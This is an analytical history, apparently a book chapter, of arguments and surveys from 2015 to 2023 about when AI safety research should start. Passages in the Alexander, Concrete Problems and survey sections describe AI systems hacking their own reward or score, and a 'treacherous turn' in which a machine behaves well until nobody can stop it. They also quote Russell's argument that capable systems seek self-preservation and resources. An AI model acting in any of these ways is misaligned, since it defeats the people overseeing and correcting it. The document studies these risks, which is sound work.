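| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of work now, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
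| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Value of soon work ÷ later work, direct model** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| **Value of soon work ÷ later work, growth model** | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The direct model's results range from work aimed at later arrival being eight times as valuable to work aimed at early arrival being 153 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt did not report whose estimate was whose, so perhaps nobody at the institute held all the lowest or all the highest views. But he noted that switching from one person's numbers to another's could turn a definite preference for one kind of work into an equally definite preference for the other. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion, while only five people estimated each of the other quantities, and they did so without a discussion.

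In the direct model, only the estimate of total effort can reverse the answer by itself. With the other two estimates at their medians, work aimed at early arrival is the better choice if the later problem would receive more than about three times as much effort as the earlier one. Four of the five estimates of this ratio were above three.

The logarithm is an assumption too, and Cotton-Barratt admitted that it was doing "quite a bit of work". If an extra unit of effort had the same effect no matter how much other people did, the term for total effort would disappear and the ratio would fall to 0.33. If its effect were inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, the ratio would be 1.04, practically a tie.

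Cotton-Barratt thought that both kinds of work were worth doing, that the truth lay between the two models, and that the models "weakly suggest" giving more attention to early arrival. He saw work aimed at later arrival as useful mainly for attracting more work, which fits Ord's advice.

His formula compares two uses of a researcher's time today, whereas sceptics were asking whether to work today or wait. Suppose a donor could instead save the money and, if AI arrives later, spend it on fully relevant research shortly before then. Ord guessed that research now has a tenth of its later value. Raising that to 0.15 for early arrival, in line with the median ratio of 1.5, makes work now on the soon problem worth 0.22 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.33 of what the saved money would achieve. The donor should therefore wait, unless work today on the soon problem is at least 45% as relevant as work done at the last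 moment.

If these medians are roughly right, the choice between starting and waiting depends largely on how bad nearsightedness is, which neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt had measured. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes his planned follow-up project, which would estimate it from history by looking at how people had expected to deal with challenges that were still to come. Others later modelled spending directly, as in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, subtitled "why we should probably be spending more now".

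With the other medians unchanged, the formula favours the soon problem only if *p*(S)/*p*(L) is above about 0.07, so somebody who thought early arrival very unlikely would get the opposite answer. The formula's answer is also reliable only if the probabilities are. Responses to Michie's 1972 poll were split about evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer, which suggests a ratio between 0.5 and 1. With the other medians from 2015, the formula gives 7.5 to 15, strongly in favour of preparing for machines that would arrive by 1992. Following that result would have meant spending those years on the safety of logic programs.

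### Alexander's problems for 2015

Scott Alexander thought the unknown-design objection underestimated what people could already study. Soon after publishing his list of worried AI researchers, he set out his reasons for concern in five steps:

1. If humanity survives, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that humanity's existence depends on its goals.
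4. Useful research on those goals is possible now.
5. People should therefore start now, since it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

He was more than 95% confident of each of the first three steps and about 50% confident of each of the last two. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true, the probability that all five are true is 21% to 25%. His readers mostly accepted the first three steps but doubted there was any point in worrying yet. He responded with three examples of problems that researchers could already work on in 2015.

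**Wireheading** is named after experiments in which doctors put electrodes into people's brains. When the electrode is in certain places, a patient given a button to activate it will press the button thousands of times an hour and lose interest in almost everything else. Alexander recalled hearing of a program that evolved pieces of code and kept those with the highest score. It ended up with code that broke into the scoring system and set its own score to an enormous number. A superintelligent machine built to cure cancer might likewise alter its record of how much cancer it had cured, then take over the world's computers to store a larger number.

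His next example came from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God even if he almost certainly doesn't exist, because the reward for being right is so great. Most people reject this argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. A machine that acted on expected value might accept it, and anybody could then control the machine by threatening a sufficiently terrible punishment, however implausible the threat.

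The third was the problem of the literal-minded genie, which Norbert Wiener had illustrated with "The Monkey's Paw" in 1960. A machine told to bring peace to the world might calculate that the surest way is to destroy all life.

These problems affect whole classes of minds, such as everything that learns from rewards, regardless of the details of a machine. Alexander would have been extraordinarily surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making. He wanted people to understand the general problems before engineers had to solve them, and wasn't proposing that anyone write a conscience in 2015 for a computer built in 2075. Physicists, similarly, know that the speed of light will be an obstacle to starships, though nobody can build one.

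This is a good answer to the story about Turing and the punch cards. Turing could not have foreseen modern hacking techniques, but he could have noticed that a machine that obeys instructions will obey them no matter who gives them. Some of the examples have stayed more relevant than others. Developers still train leading systems partly by reinforcement learning, so a learner that games its own score remains a practical problem. Systems that explicitly calculate expected utilities did not become the main kind of AI, so a solution to Pascal's Wager would have been less useful to the people who built the systems that did.

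Alexander also argued that people could not leave these problems to successors with better information. One of his reasons was what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A machine that humans can switch off will pursue a cure for cancer by inventing medicines, because humans will support that. Once nobody can stop it, it may switch to a more drastic method if that works better. Years of good results from weaker machines would then be misleading. Alexander compared this with heroin, which animals never evolved a defence against because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it.

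If the treacherous turn argument is right, people may learn the wrong lesson from Brooks's annoying and grumpy machines, and researchers would learn less by waiting than Ord supposed. But if researchers can't trust tests on weaker machines, they have little reason to trust untested theory. The argument therefore makes the problem look harder whenever researchers work on it, but it doesn't make 2015 a much better time to solve it.

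Another reason to start early was that an intelligence explosion, if one happened, might take only days or months and leave no time for trial and error. Alexander's last reason was that research often runs late. The organisers of the 1956 AI workshop at Dartmouth College had given themselves two months to teach computers to understand language. Philosophers had been discussing Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the median forecast left only another 25 years to find one.

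The argument from general problems would justify starting at almost any date. Wiener could have begun on the genie problem in 1960, and philosophers did begin on Pascal's Wager in the seventeenth century. Only the forecast of 25 years gives a reason to start in 2015 in particular. The Wager's 345-year history also weakens Alexander's case, because a few more people may not solve what so many able people could not. But he was asking for little. He did not want society to put all its resources into the work, and he pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times more from one fight than anyone had ever spent on AI risk. He thought the field was short mainly of clever people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI. A fairly small chance of success could be enough to justify such a modest effort.

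### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Many people who preferred to wait planned to start safety research when AGI was clearly getting close. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this moment would never come.

He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, the response rate fell to 10%. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and they see others who also look calm.

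Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish for going. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent, because experts would always be able to argue about what the signs of its approach meant.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence was that inventions can seem decades away to the people about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that people outside the leading team know even less, since progress depends on whoever knows most. He also thought that researchers judged the distance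 to AGI by how hard their work felt with current tools. Frontier work always feels hard, he argued, even though a graduate student could probably do in a week most of what had been possible in machine learning five years earlier.

At a conference, a panel of famous researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them replied, much more tentatively than before. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous "it", like Selman's about the Styrofoam table. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist doubted they would reach 80% or 90%. Within months, by Yudkowsky's account, a new result reached about 70%, which was still below the panellist's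 threshold but closer to it.

The examples of Wright and Fermi show that an expert's feeling that a technology is far off is poor evidence that it is. Experts seem to feel much the same about a technology nobody knows how to build whether it is five years away or fifty. The examples don't show that AGI was near, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that they did. He could just as easily have cited forecasts that expected a technology too soon, such as Herbert Simon's about computer chess.

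The comparison with the smoke-filled room is weaker. The students all saw the same smoke and could have reported it in a minute, whereas AI researchers disagreed about whether there was any danger, and responding to it might have taken years of their careers. Some of those who looked calm in 2017 probably were. Still, the senior colleagues who confided their worries only to Russell may have had the fear of embarrassment that Yudkowsky described. Cotton-Barratt had made the related point in 2015 that if there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, people who prepare for it will look foolish in most of the other 99% of cases, and it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years looking foolish.

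Yudkowsky's argument gives no starting date either. If no clear sign will ever come, that was as true in 1950 as in 2017, and someone who began work in 1950 could not have used the results for decades. The argument does count against waiting for a sign that nobody has specified. Yudkowsky borrowed an analogy from Russell, and Time's *Stuart Russell* gives a later version of it. Aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who said it was too early to prepare should at least have a schedule of what to do and when, and that anyone without one was putting things off.

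A sceptic can meet this demand by naming signs in advance. Oren Etzioni later named some, calling them "canaries" after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, replied that such signs help only if they appear well before AGI. A sceptic therefore also needs to estimate how much warning the signs would give.

Yudkowsky also proposed that people who sincerely meant to start later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for aligning AGI, assuming if necessary that it would resemble current technology. He wanted them to do some useful work on the scheme and then publish it, however bad it was. He expected that many of those who said that nothing could be done had never spent two hours trying.

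## 2016 to 2022: safety enters machine learning and researchers are surveyed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, six machine-learning researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Their affiliations made it hard to dismiss them as outsiders. The paper had already been published when Yudkowsky complained that people who thought nothing could be done about AI safety had probably never tried.

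They wrote only about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine-learning system. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without mentioning superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrated each problem:

- negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way
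- reward hacking: it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision
- scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, such as whether something on the floor is rubbish or somebody's phone
- safe exploration: it experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet
- distributional shift: methods it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

### The robot and the vase

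Side effects were one of the problems this research addressed. Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

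Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the surroundings. The simplest version subtracts more reward the further the room is from its initial state. But the robot would then lose reward when people moved things, so it would try to stop them.

A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. Changes that other people make then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. But standing still can be harmful, for instance if the robot is carrying something heavy. The designer could instead start from a clumsy method that is known to be safe and let the robot improve on it. All of these penalties also depend on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning fan can count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

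Another idea was to penalise the robot's power to change things, so that it would not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure of this power, called empowerment, tracks how precisely an agent can control what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts for only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot with this penalty might also smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

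Amodei and colleagues suggested a simple first experiment. An agent in a simulated room has to move a block past many vases, and nobody tells it to avoid them. The vases are in different places each time, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. If a general penalty makes it avoid them, researchers can try the same penalty in more realistic settings and on new tasks.

Researchers could run this experiment in 2016. They could propose a method, watch it fail and find out why without knowing how anyone would build AGI. Andrew Ng had said he didn't know how to work productively on AI turning evil, but people could make progress on this related problem, and some soon did. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simulated environments that includes a task of getting from one place to another without doing anything irreversible. It also reports that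 inverse reward design, a method that treats the designer's stated reward as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree.

This is good evidence against the claim that nobody could do anything useful yet, but a sceptic could accept the whole paper and still think it was too early to work on superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues admitted that these faults might not occur in the fairly simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct them as they arose. An advertising system with an obvious fault, for example, would lose some revenue until somebody replaced it. They expected the problems to become more serious as systems grew more autonomous and worked in more complex environments, but this was a forecast. It was also uncertain whether a penalty that protects vases in a simulation would restrain a machine much more intelligent than its designers.

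Some parts of the list have remained more useful than others. Office-cleaning robots did not become the most important AI systems, but companies later trained chatbots using a version of one of the list's suggestions for scalable oversight, which was to train a model to predict the reward so that people would have to judge only a small fraction of cases. Some critics thought the list was too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and focused on the difficulties that a technical design framework had not adequately addressed.

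### What machine-learning researchers said in 2016

AI Impacts ran its first survey in May and June 2016, so most respondents had probably not read *Concrete Problems* when they answered. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

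The survey invitation offered money and did not mention risk. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, explained that this made it hard for people to let their opinions about the questions determine whether they replied. The precaution was sensible, but she pointed out that nearly four times as many people had not replied as had, and their opinions were unknown.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined AI safety research broadly, much as the 2023 survey later did. The examples shown to respondents included research on long-term existential risks, formal verification, interpretability and policy.

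The question was how much society should prioritise this research relative to how much it already did. About 48% of respondents chose "more" or "much more", and 11% or 12% chose "less" or "much less". (The text and the full table of results in Grace and colleagues' paper differ by a percentage point, and AI Impacts later restated the first figure as 49%.)

Respondents also read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about machines that do exactly what people ask, including his claim that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help it do its task. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% rated working on it *today* as "less valuable" or "much less valuable" than working on other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it more valuable.

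In her summary for AI Impacts, Grace wrote that there was broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". She correctly noted that a third of respondents thought Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field, which means that nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable. The survey supports her on the premises, but if the conclusion is that more people should work on Russell's problem immediately, most respondents seem to have rejected it.

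Their timelines probably explain some of this. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI only after 45 years. In response to another question, on whether concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 74 people described the misunderstandings they considered most important. Thirteen wrote that people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and nine wrote that people underestimated the distance to general or open-ended abilities. Only two thought people overestimated the distance.

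The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Grace pointed out that someone who thought this outcome very likely could still not support safety research, if they considered the situation hopeless.

### Two later surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to 3,030 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. Among the respondents, 68% wanted the tech industry, universities, governments and others to give AI safety research higher priority.

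Zhang and colleagues warned that the large difference from 2016, three years earlier, might have come from their change to the definition of safety research. They described it as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Their examples were interpretability, robustness to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and alignment with the operator's true intentions. Existential risk and policy research were no longer among the examples. Someone who thought talk of extinction was silly could still want more of this research, since it would also make products work better. Zhang and colleagues gave the 2016 figure as 47%, but the shorter version of their paper gave it as 49%.

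They also asked the researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems carefully over the next ten years. The researchers' top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated almost everything on the list highly, but they considered making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" less important than the American public did in a similar survey. Many of those who wanted more safety research were probably thinking of systems such as cars and power grids.

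AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 with almost all the original questions, which makes the effect of the new definition easier to judge. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies from about 4,271 researchers, or 17%. This time 69% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The survey kept the 2016 definition, which included existential risk among its examples, so the definition cannot explain the change since 2016.

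| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise safety research more or much more | about 48% | 69% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
| It is not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% |
| Working on it today is more or much more valuable than working on other problems | 8% | 27% |
| It is as valuable | 28% | 33% |
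| It is less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% |

The share who answered "more" to the first question was 35% in both years. Nearly all the growth was in "much more", which rose from 14% to 33% on AI Impacts' figures, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The shift came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the public excitement that followed can't have caused it.

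Researchers had come to see much more value in working on Russell's problem immediately, but they were still far more likely to call it important than to prioritize it. In 2022, 58% called it at least very important, and fewer than half as many thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, though 48% of respondents gave at least 10% and a quarter gave zero. Grace (2022) thought "extremely bad" had been ambiguous, so she added two questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% for any such outcome caused by future AI advances, and 10% for one caused by people's inability to control AI. The second number should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so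 the difference may be due to chance, or perhaps the more specific scenario seemed more likely. Either way, readers can conclude little from the difference.

AI Impacts again presented the survey as a study of "progress in artificial intelligence", but respondents may have guessed some of its purpose from the MIRI logo. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, was well known for its alarming views on AI, so the logo could have put off sceptics. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the analysis, said in a forum discussion, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), that there was no good way to measure any bias from the logo.

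### Researchers who worked on language

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who worked on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. This field produced large language models. The survey recruited respondents through mailing lists, Twitter and a conference. Of those who replied, 327 had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, which was about 5% of all the people who had done so. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

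Fifty-eight per cent of respondents agreed that understanding the potential development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Michael and colleagues did not define AGI, because any definition would have drawn objections. They told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt, so those who agreed may have meant very different things by the term.

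36% agreed with another statement, that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Some respondents thought the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems.

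Both percentages exclude the fairly small number of people who gave no opinion. At least about a fifth of respondents must have thought AGI should be a priority without finding such a catastrophe plausible. They may have cared more about jobs, since 73% thought automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### People who worked on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a much smaller survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) gives a median answer of 20% for too little technical safety research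 and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people who deployed them intended.

These numbers are several times higher than the 5% from machine-learning researchers, or the 2% that Zhang's group found with a similar question. Some of the gap must come from selection, because people who think AI is likely to ruin the future are more likely to work on AI safety. These respondents had also spent far more time on the subject, which may have made their estimates more accurate. We can't tell from the surveys how much each explanation contributes. Bensinger's questions were also broader. Some respondents pointed out that a wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best possible one, so their answers are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

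Even this group disagreed widely, with one person putting both probabilities at about 2% and another putting both above 95%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give more than 10% on the first question, but only 11 of the 19 respondents he could check did so. He thought this was partly because the field had changed since he first made the prediction in 2017.

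His first question came closest to asking how much harm neglecting safety research would do. But he explained in his notes that "enough" research meant a huge effort by civilisation, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. The 20% is therefore an estimate of what such an effort might save, and is very weak evidence about the value of an extra researcher in 2021.

One respondent was much more hopeful about a world in which 10,000 researchers spent 200 years carefully building the first AGI than about one in which the same people spent that time on research and then handed over a blueprint, which the builders might ignore. On this view, much of the most useful safety work has to happen while people are building the system, however early the rest begins.

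### More of a small field

The most quoted result of these surveys is that about two-thirds of machine-learning researchers wanted more safety research. It is easy to overinterpret, because the answers don't show how large an increase each person wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI researcher in a thousand works on safety. Someone who thinks it should be two in a thousand wants to double the number and could reasonably answer "much more", while leaving the other 998, probably including themselves, on other work. A colleague who thinks half of all AI researchers should switch to safety immediately would give the same answer.

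The question also didn't ask respondents what society should do less of, when the extra research should start, or whether they would do any of it. Because respondents compared their ideal amount of safety research with the current amount, their answers depend on how big the field already was. Funding for safety grew between 2016 and 2022, so people whose ideal had stayed the same should have become less likely to ask for more. The rise to 69% therefore understates how far opinion had moved if respondents knew roughly how much safety research there was, though many may not have known.

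The question about Russell's problem is better evidence of urgency because it mentions today and compares the problem with other uses of a researcher's time. But it is also flawed, because it covers only one kind of safety research. Someone could think work on Russell's problem is premature and still think work on the safety of driverless cars is urgent.

Some safety researchers thought surveys made their colleagues sound more sympathetic to AI safety than they were. In their experience, many people in machine learning disliked the words "safety" and "value alignment" and laughed at discussions of superintelligence as science fiction. Safety was becoming respectable mainly through its association with robustness and reliability. They also argued that a researcher could agree that an argument points to an important problem without thinking that people should be working now to prevent an existential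 catastrophe.

This last point is right, and the 2016 answers support it. The rest is anecdotal, and people's impressions of their own field can be badly wrong. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict one another's answers. On average, they expected 47% of respondents to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Their predictions about AGI were much more accurate, and most knew that opinion was divided.

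People may also have been more candid in a confidential survey than in front of colleagues, so both the mockery and the 69% could be real. The mockery would still have had an effect. Michael and colleagues point out that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they believe the field doesn't value it.

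## 2023: leading researchers call the risk urgent, and others object

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they now thought machines might outthink people much sooner than they had believed, and that nobody knew how to keep such machines under control. Most of the evidence came from two OpenAI systems, the chatbot ChatGPT and the more capable language model GPT-4, released in March 2023. LeCun had seen the same evidence but was not alarmed.

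### The pause letter

About a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, published a much more demanding one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the protocols. The signatories also asked for public funding of technical safety research.

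In 2015, signatories only had to agree that safety research was timely. The 2023 signatories said when to act, replying "That point is now" to OpenAI's statement that it might be important "at some point" to get an independent review before training new systems.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not explain how anyone could meet its standard of safety in six months. Experts could perhaps have agreed on tests and audits in that time. But Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, read more about AI safety that year and concluded that researchers did not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable. If he was right, that research could have started during the pause but would have been far from finished when the pause ended.

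More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The total later passed 31,000, but none of the leading companies paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company in July. He also had a poor record on timing. In 2014, according to the New Statesman, he expected a risk of something "seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most.

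Hinton did not sign. He told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google, his employer, or other companies in public until he had left. Researchers who did not sign may therefore still have been worried.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, and The New York Times published its interview with him on 1 May. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Hinton later said in an interview for the University of Edinburgh that he had left because he was old, and had "used the opportunity to warn about the dangers of AI", although the usual account was that he had resigned to speak out.

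He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but language models made him doubt this. A chatbot could explain why a joke was funny and solve brain teasers. In an interview for Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he called this "way more reasoning than we thought these things could do".

He also began to think that digital computers had a basic advantage over brains. At a conference two days after the newspaper interview appeared, he said that models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain but held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Many copies of one model can run on different machines and immediately share whatever any of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it to others slowly and painfully.

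The point about copies applies to any digital neural network, including those Hinton trained in the 1980s, so it was not new evidence. It became alarming only when the networks seemed able to reason.

Geoffrey Hinton came to expect general-purpose AI much sooner than he had before. While still at Google, he told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected it in "20 to 50 years", and that "now I think it may be 20 years or less" (quoted by Futurism). By May his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In an interview reprinted by Technology Times, he described his old view as "plenty of time: 30 to 50 years". The lower end of his old estimate differs by ten years between the interviews, and he was describing it from memory after he had changed his mind.

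Hinton's warning carried extra weight because he had been right about neural networks when most experts were wrong. When he arrived at Edinburgh University as a graduate student in 1972, almost everybody there told him they were a waste of time. He kept promising his supervisor that he would switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make them work within six months, and then asking for another six. Being right about the method doesn't make him a reliable judge of timing, though, and by his own account he had misjudged how fast neural networks would improve.

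He had no research programme to propose. He told the conference that he wished he had a simple solution, and that people should think hard together about whether there was one. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. In the Edinburgh interview he still described the existential threat as "longer term". He had concentrated on it because people already recognised the other dangers and many dismissed this one as science fiction.

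### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio gave a more detailed account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood its arguments, but they did not change what he worked on. He thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", and that it would probably be so different from existing systems that it was hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Ng and Brooks had made the same unknown-design objection. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

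When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was then visibly better at reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little in the basic design and mainly used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also spent over two years on a new training method that he thought might supply what was still missing. He now expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

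GPT-4 led Bengio to expect human-level AI sooner, and it weakened his reason for thinking safety research was premature. If human-level AI might descend from GPT-4, researchers already had a relevant system to study. This eased the problem Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will be useful.

Bengio also worried about dangers that did not require human-level AI. A malicious user could repurpose a harmless-looking language model with a little extra training, at almost no cost and without much technical skill. He thought this could lead to catastrophe within a few years, which was one of his reasons for signing the pause letter.

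Bengio's new estimate gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. That range is surprisingly precise for someone who had just discovered that his previous estimate was badly wrong, and in the same essay he warned researchers on both sides, himself included, against overconfidence. The range matches Hinton's, but this is weak confirmation because they knew each other's arguments. Bengio cited Hinton's point about digital computers and added that speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second.

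Bengio wrote the essay partly to correct a BBC headline of 31 May, which said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told anyone this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their careers on the idea that their work was good for humanity.

### The extinction statement

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by OpenAI head Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies.

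The statement makes a stronger claim about the danger than the 2015 letter did, but it contains no specific request. Altman could therefore sign it without delaying any of OpenAI's work, and Hinton could sign it even though he thought a halt was unrealistic. As a result, people who disagreed about what to do, including some with a commercial interest in building the systems, endorsed the same description of the risk.

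### LeCun and the turbojet

LeCun, by then the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known reply. In June, BBC News reported his view that it was too early to ask how to make human-level AI safe. He compared this to asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expected the same to happen with AI. Analytics India Magazine reported that he thought superintelligence was decades away.

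The comparison has considerable merit. Engineers learned much of what keeps jet engines safe, such as where the blades crack and how often to inspect them, by building and running engines. Someone who tried to write the inspection manual in 1930, before any jet engine had run, would have wasted most of the effort.

But the history of jets is less comforting than LeCun suggested. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so at least one person already had a design, though most experts ignored it. Jet airliners entered service only 22 years later, which left plenty of time for safety work. Yet investigators learned how badly metal fatigue could weaken a pressurised cabin only after two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954. They could learn from the crashes because other people were still alive to investigate them. Anyone who thinks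 the first serious failure of a superhuman machine might be irreversible will want more of the safety work done beforehand.

LeCun answered that people who realise a machine is unsafe won't build it. Hinton doubted this, saying that nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft. The failure of the pause letter is only weak evidence for Hinton's view, since the companies that carried on had not accepted that their next models would be unsafe.

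### The charge of distraction

Other critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The pause letter's first reference was to a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The four published a reply within days, arguing that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were doing now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

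The pause letter mentioned present concerns, including propaganda and job losses, and Bengio had worked on discrimination by AI systems for years. But someone can mention a problem and still draw attention away from it, so judging the charge of distraction requires evidence about how audiences respond.

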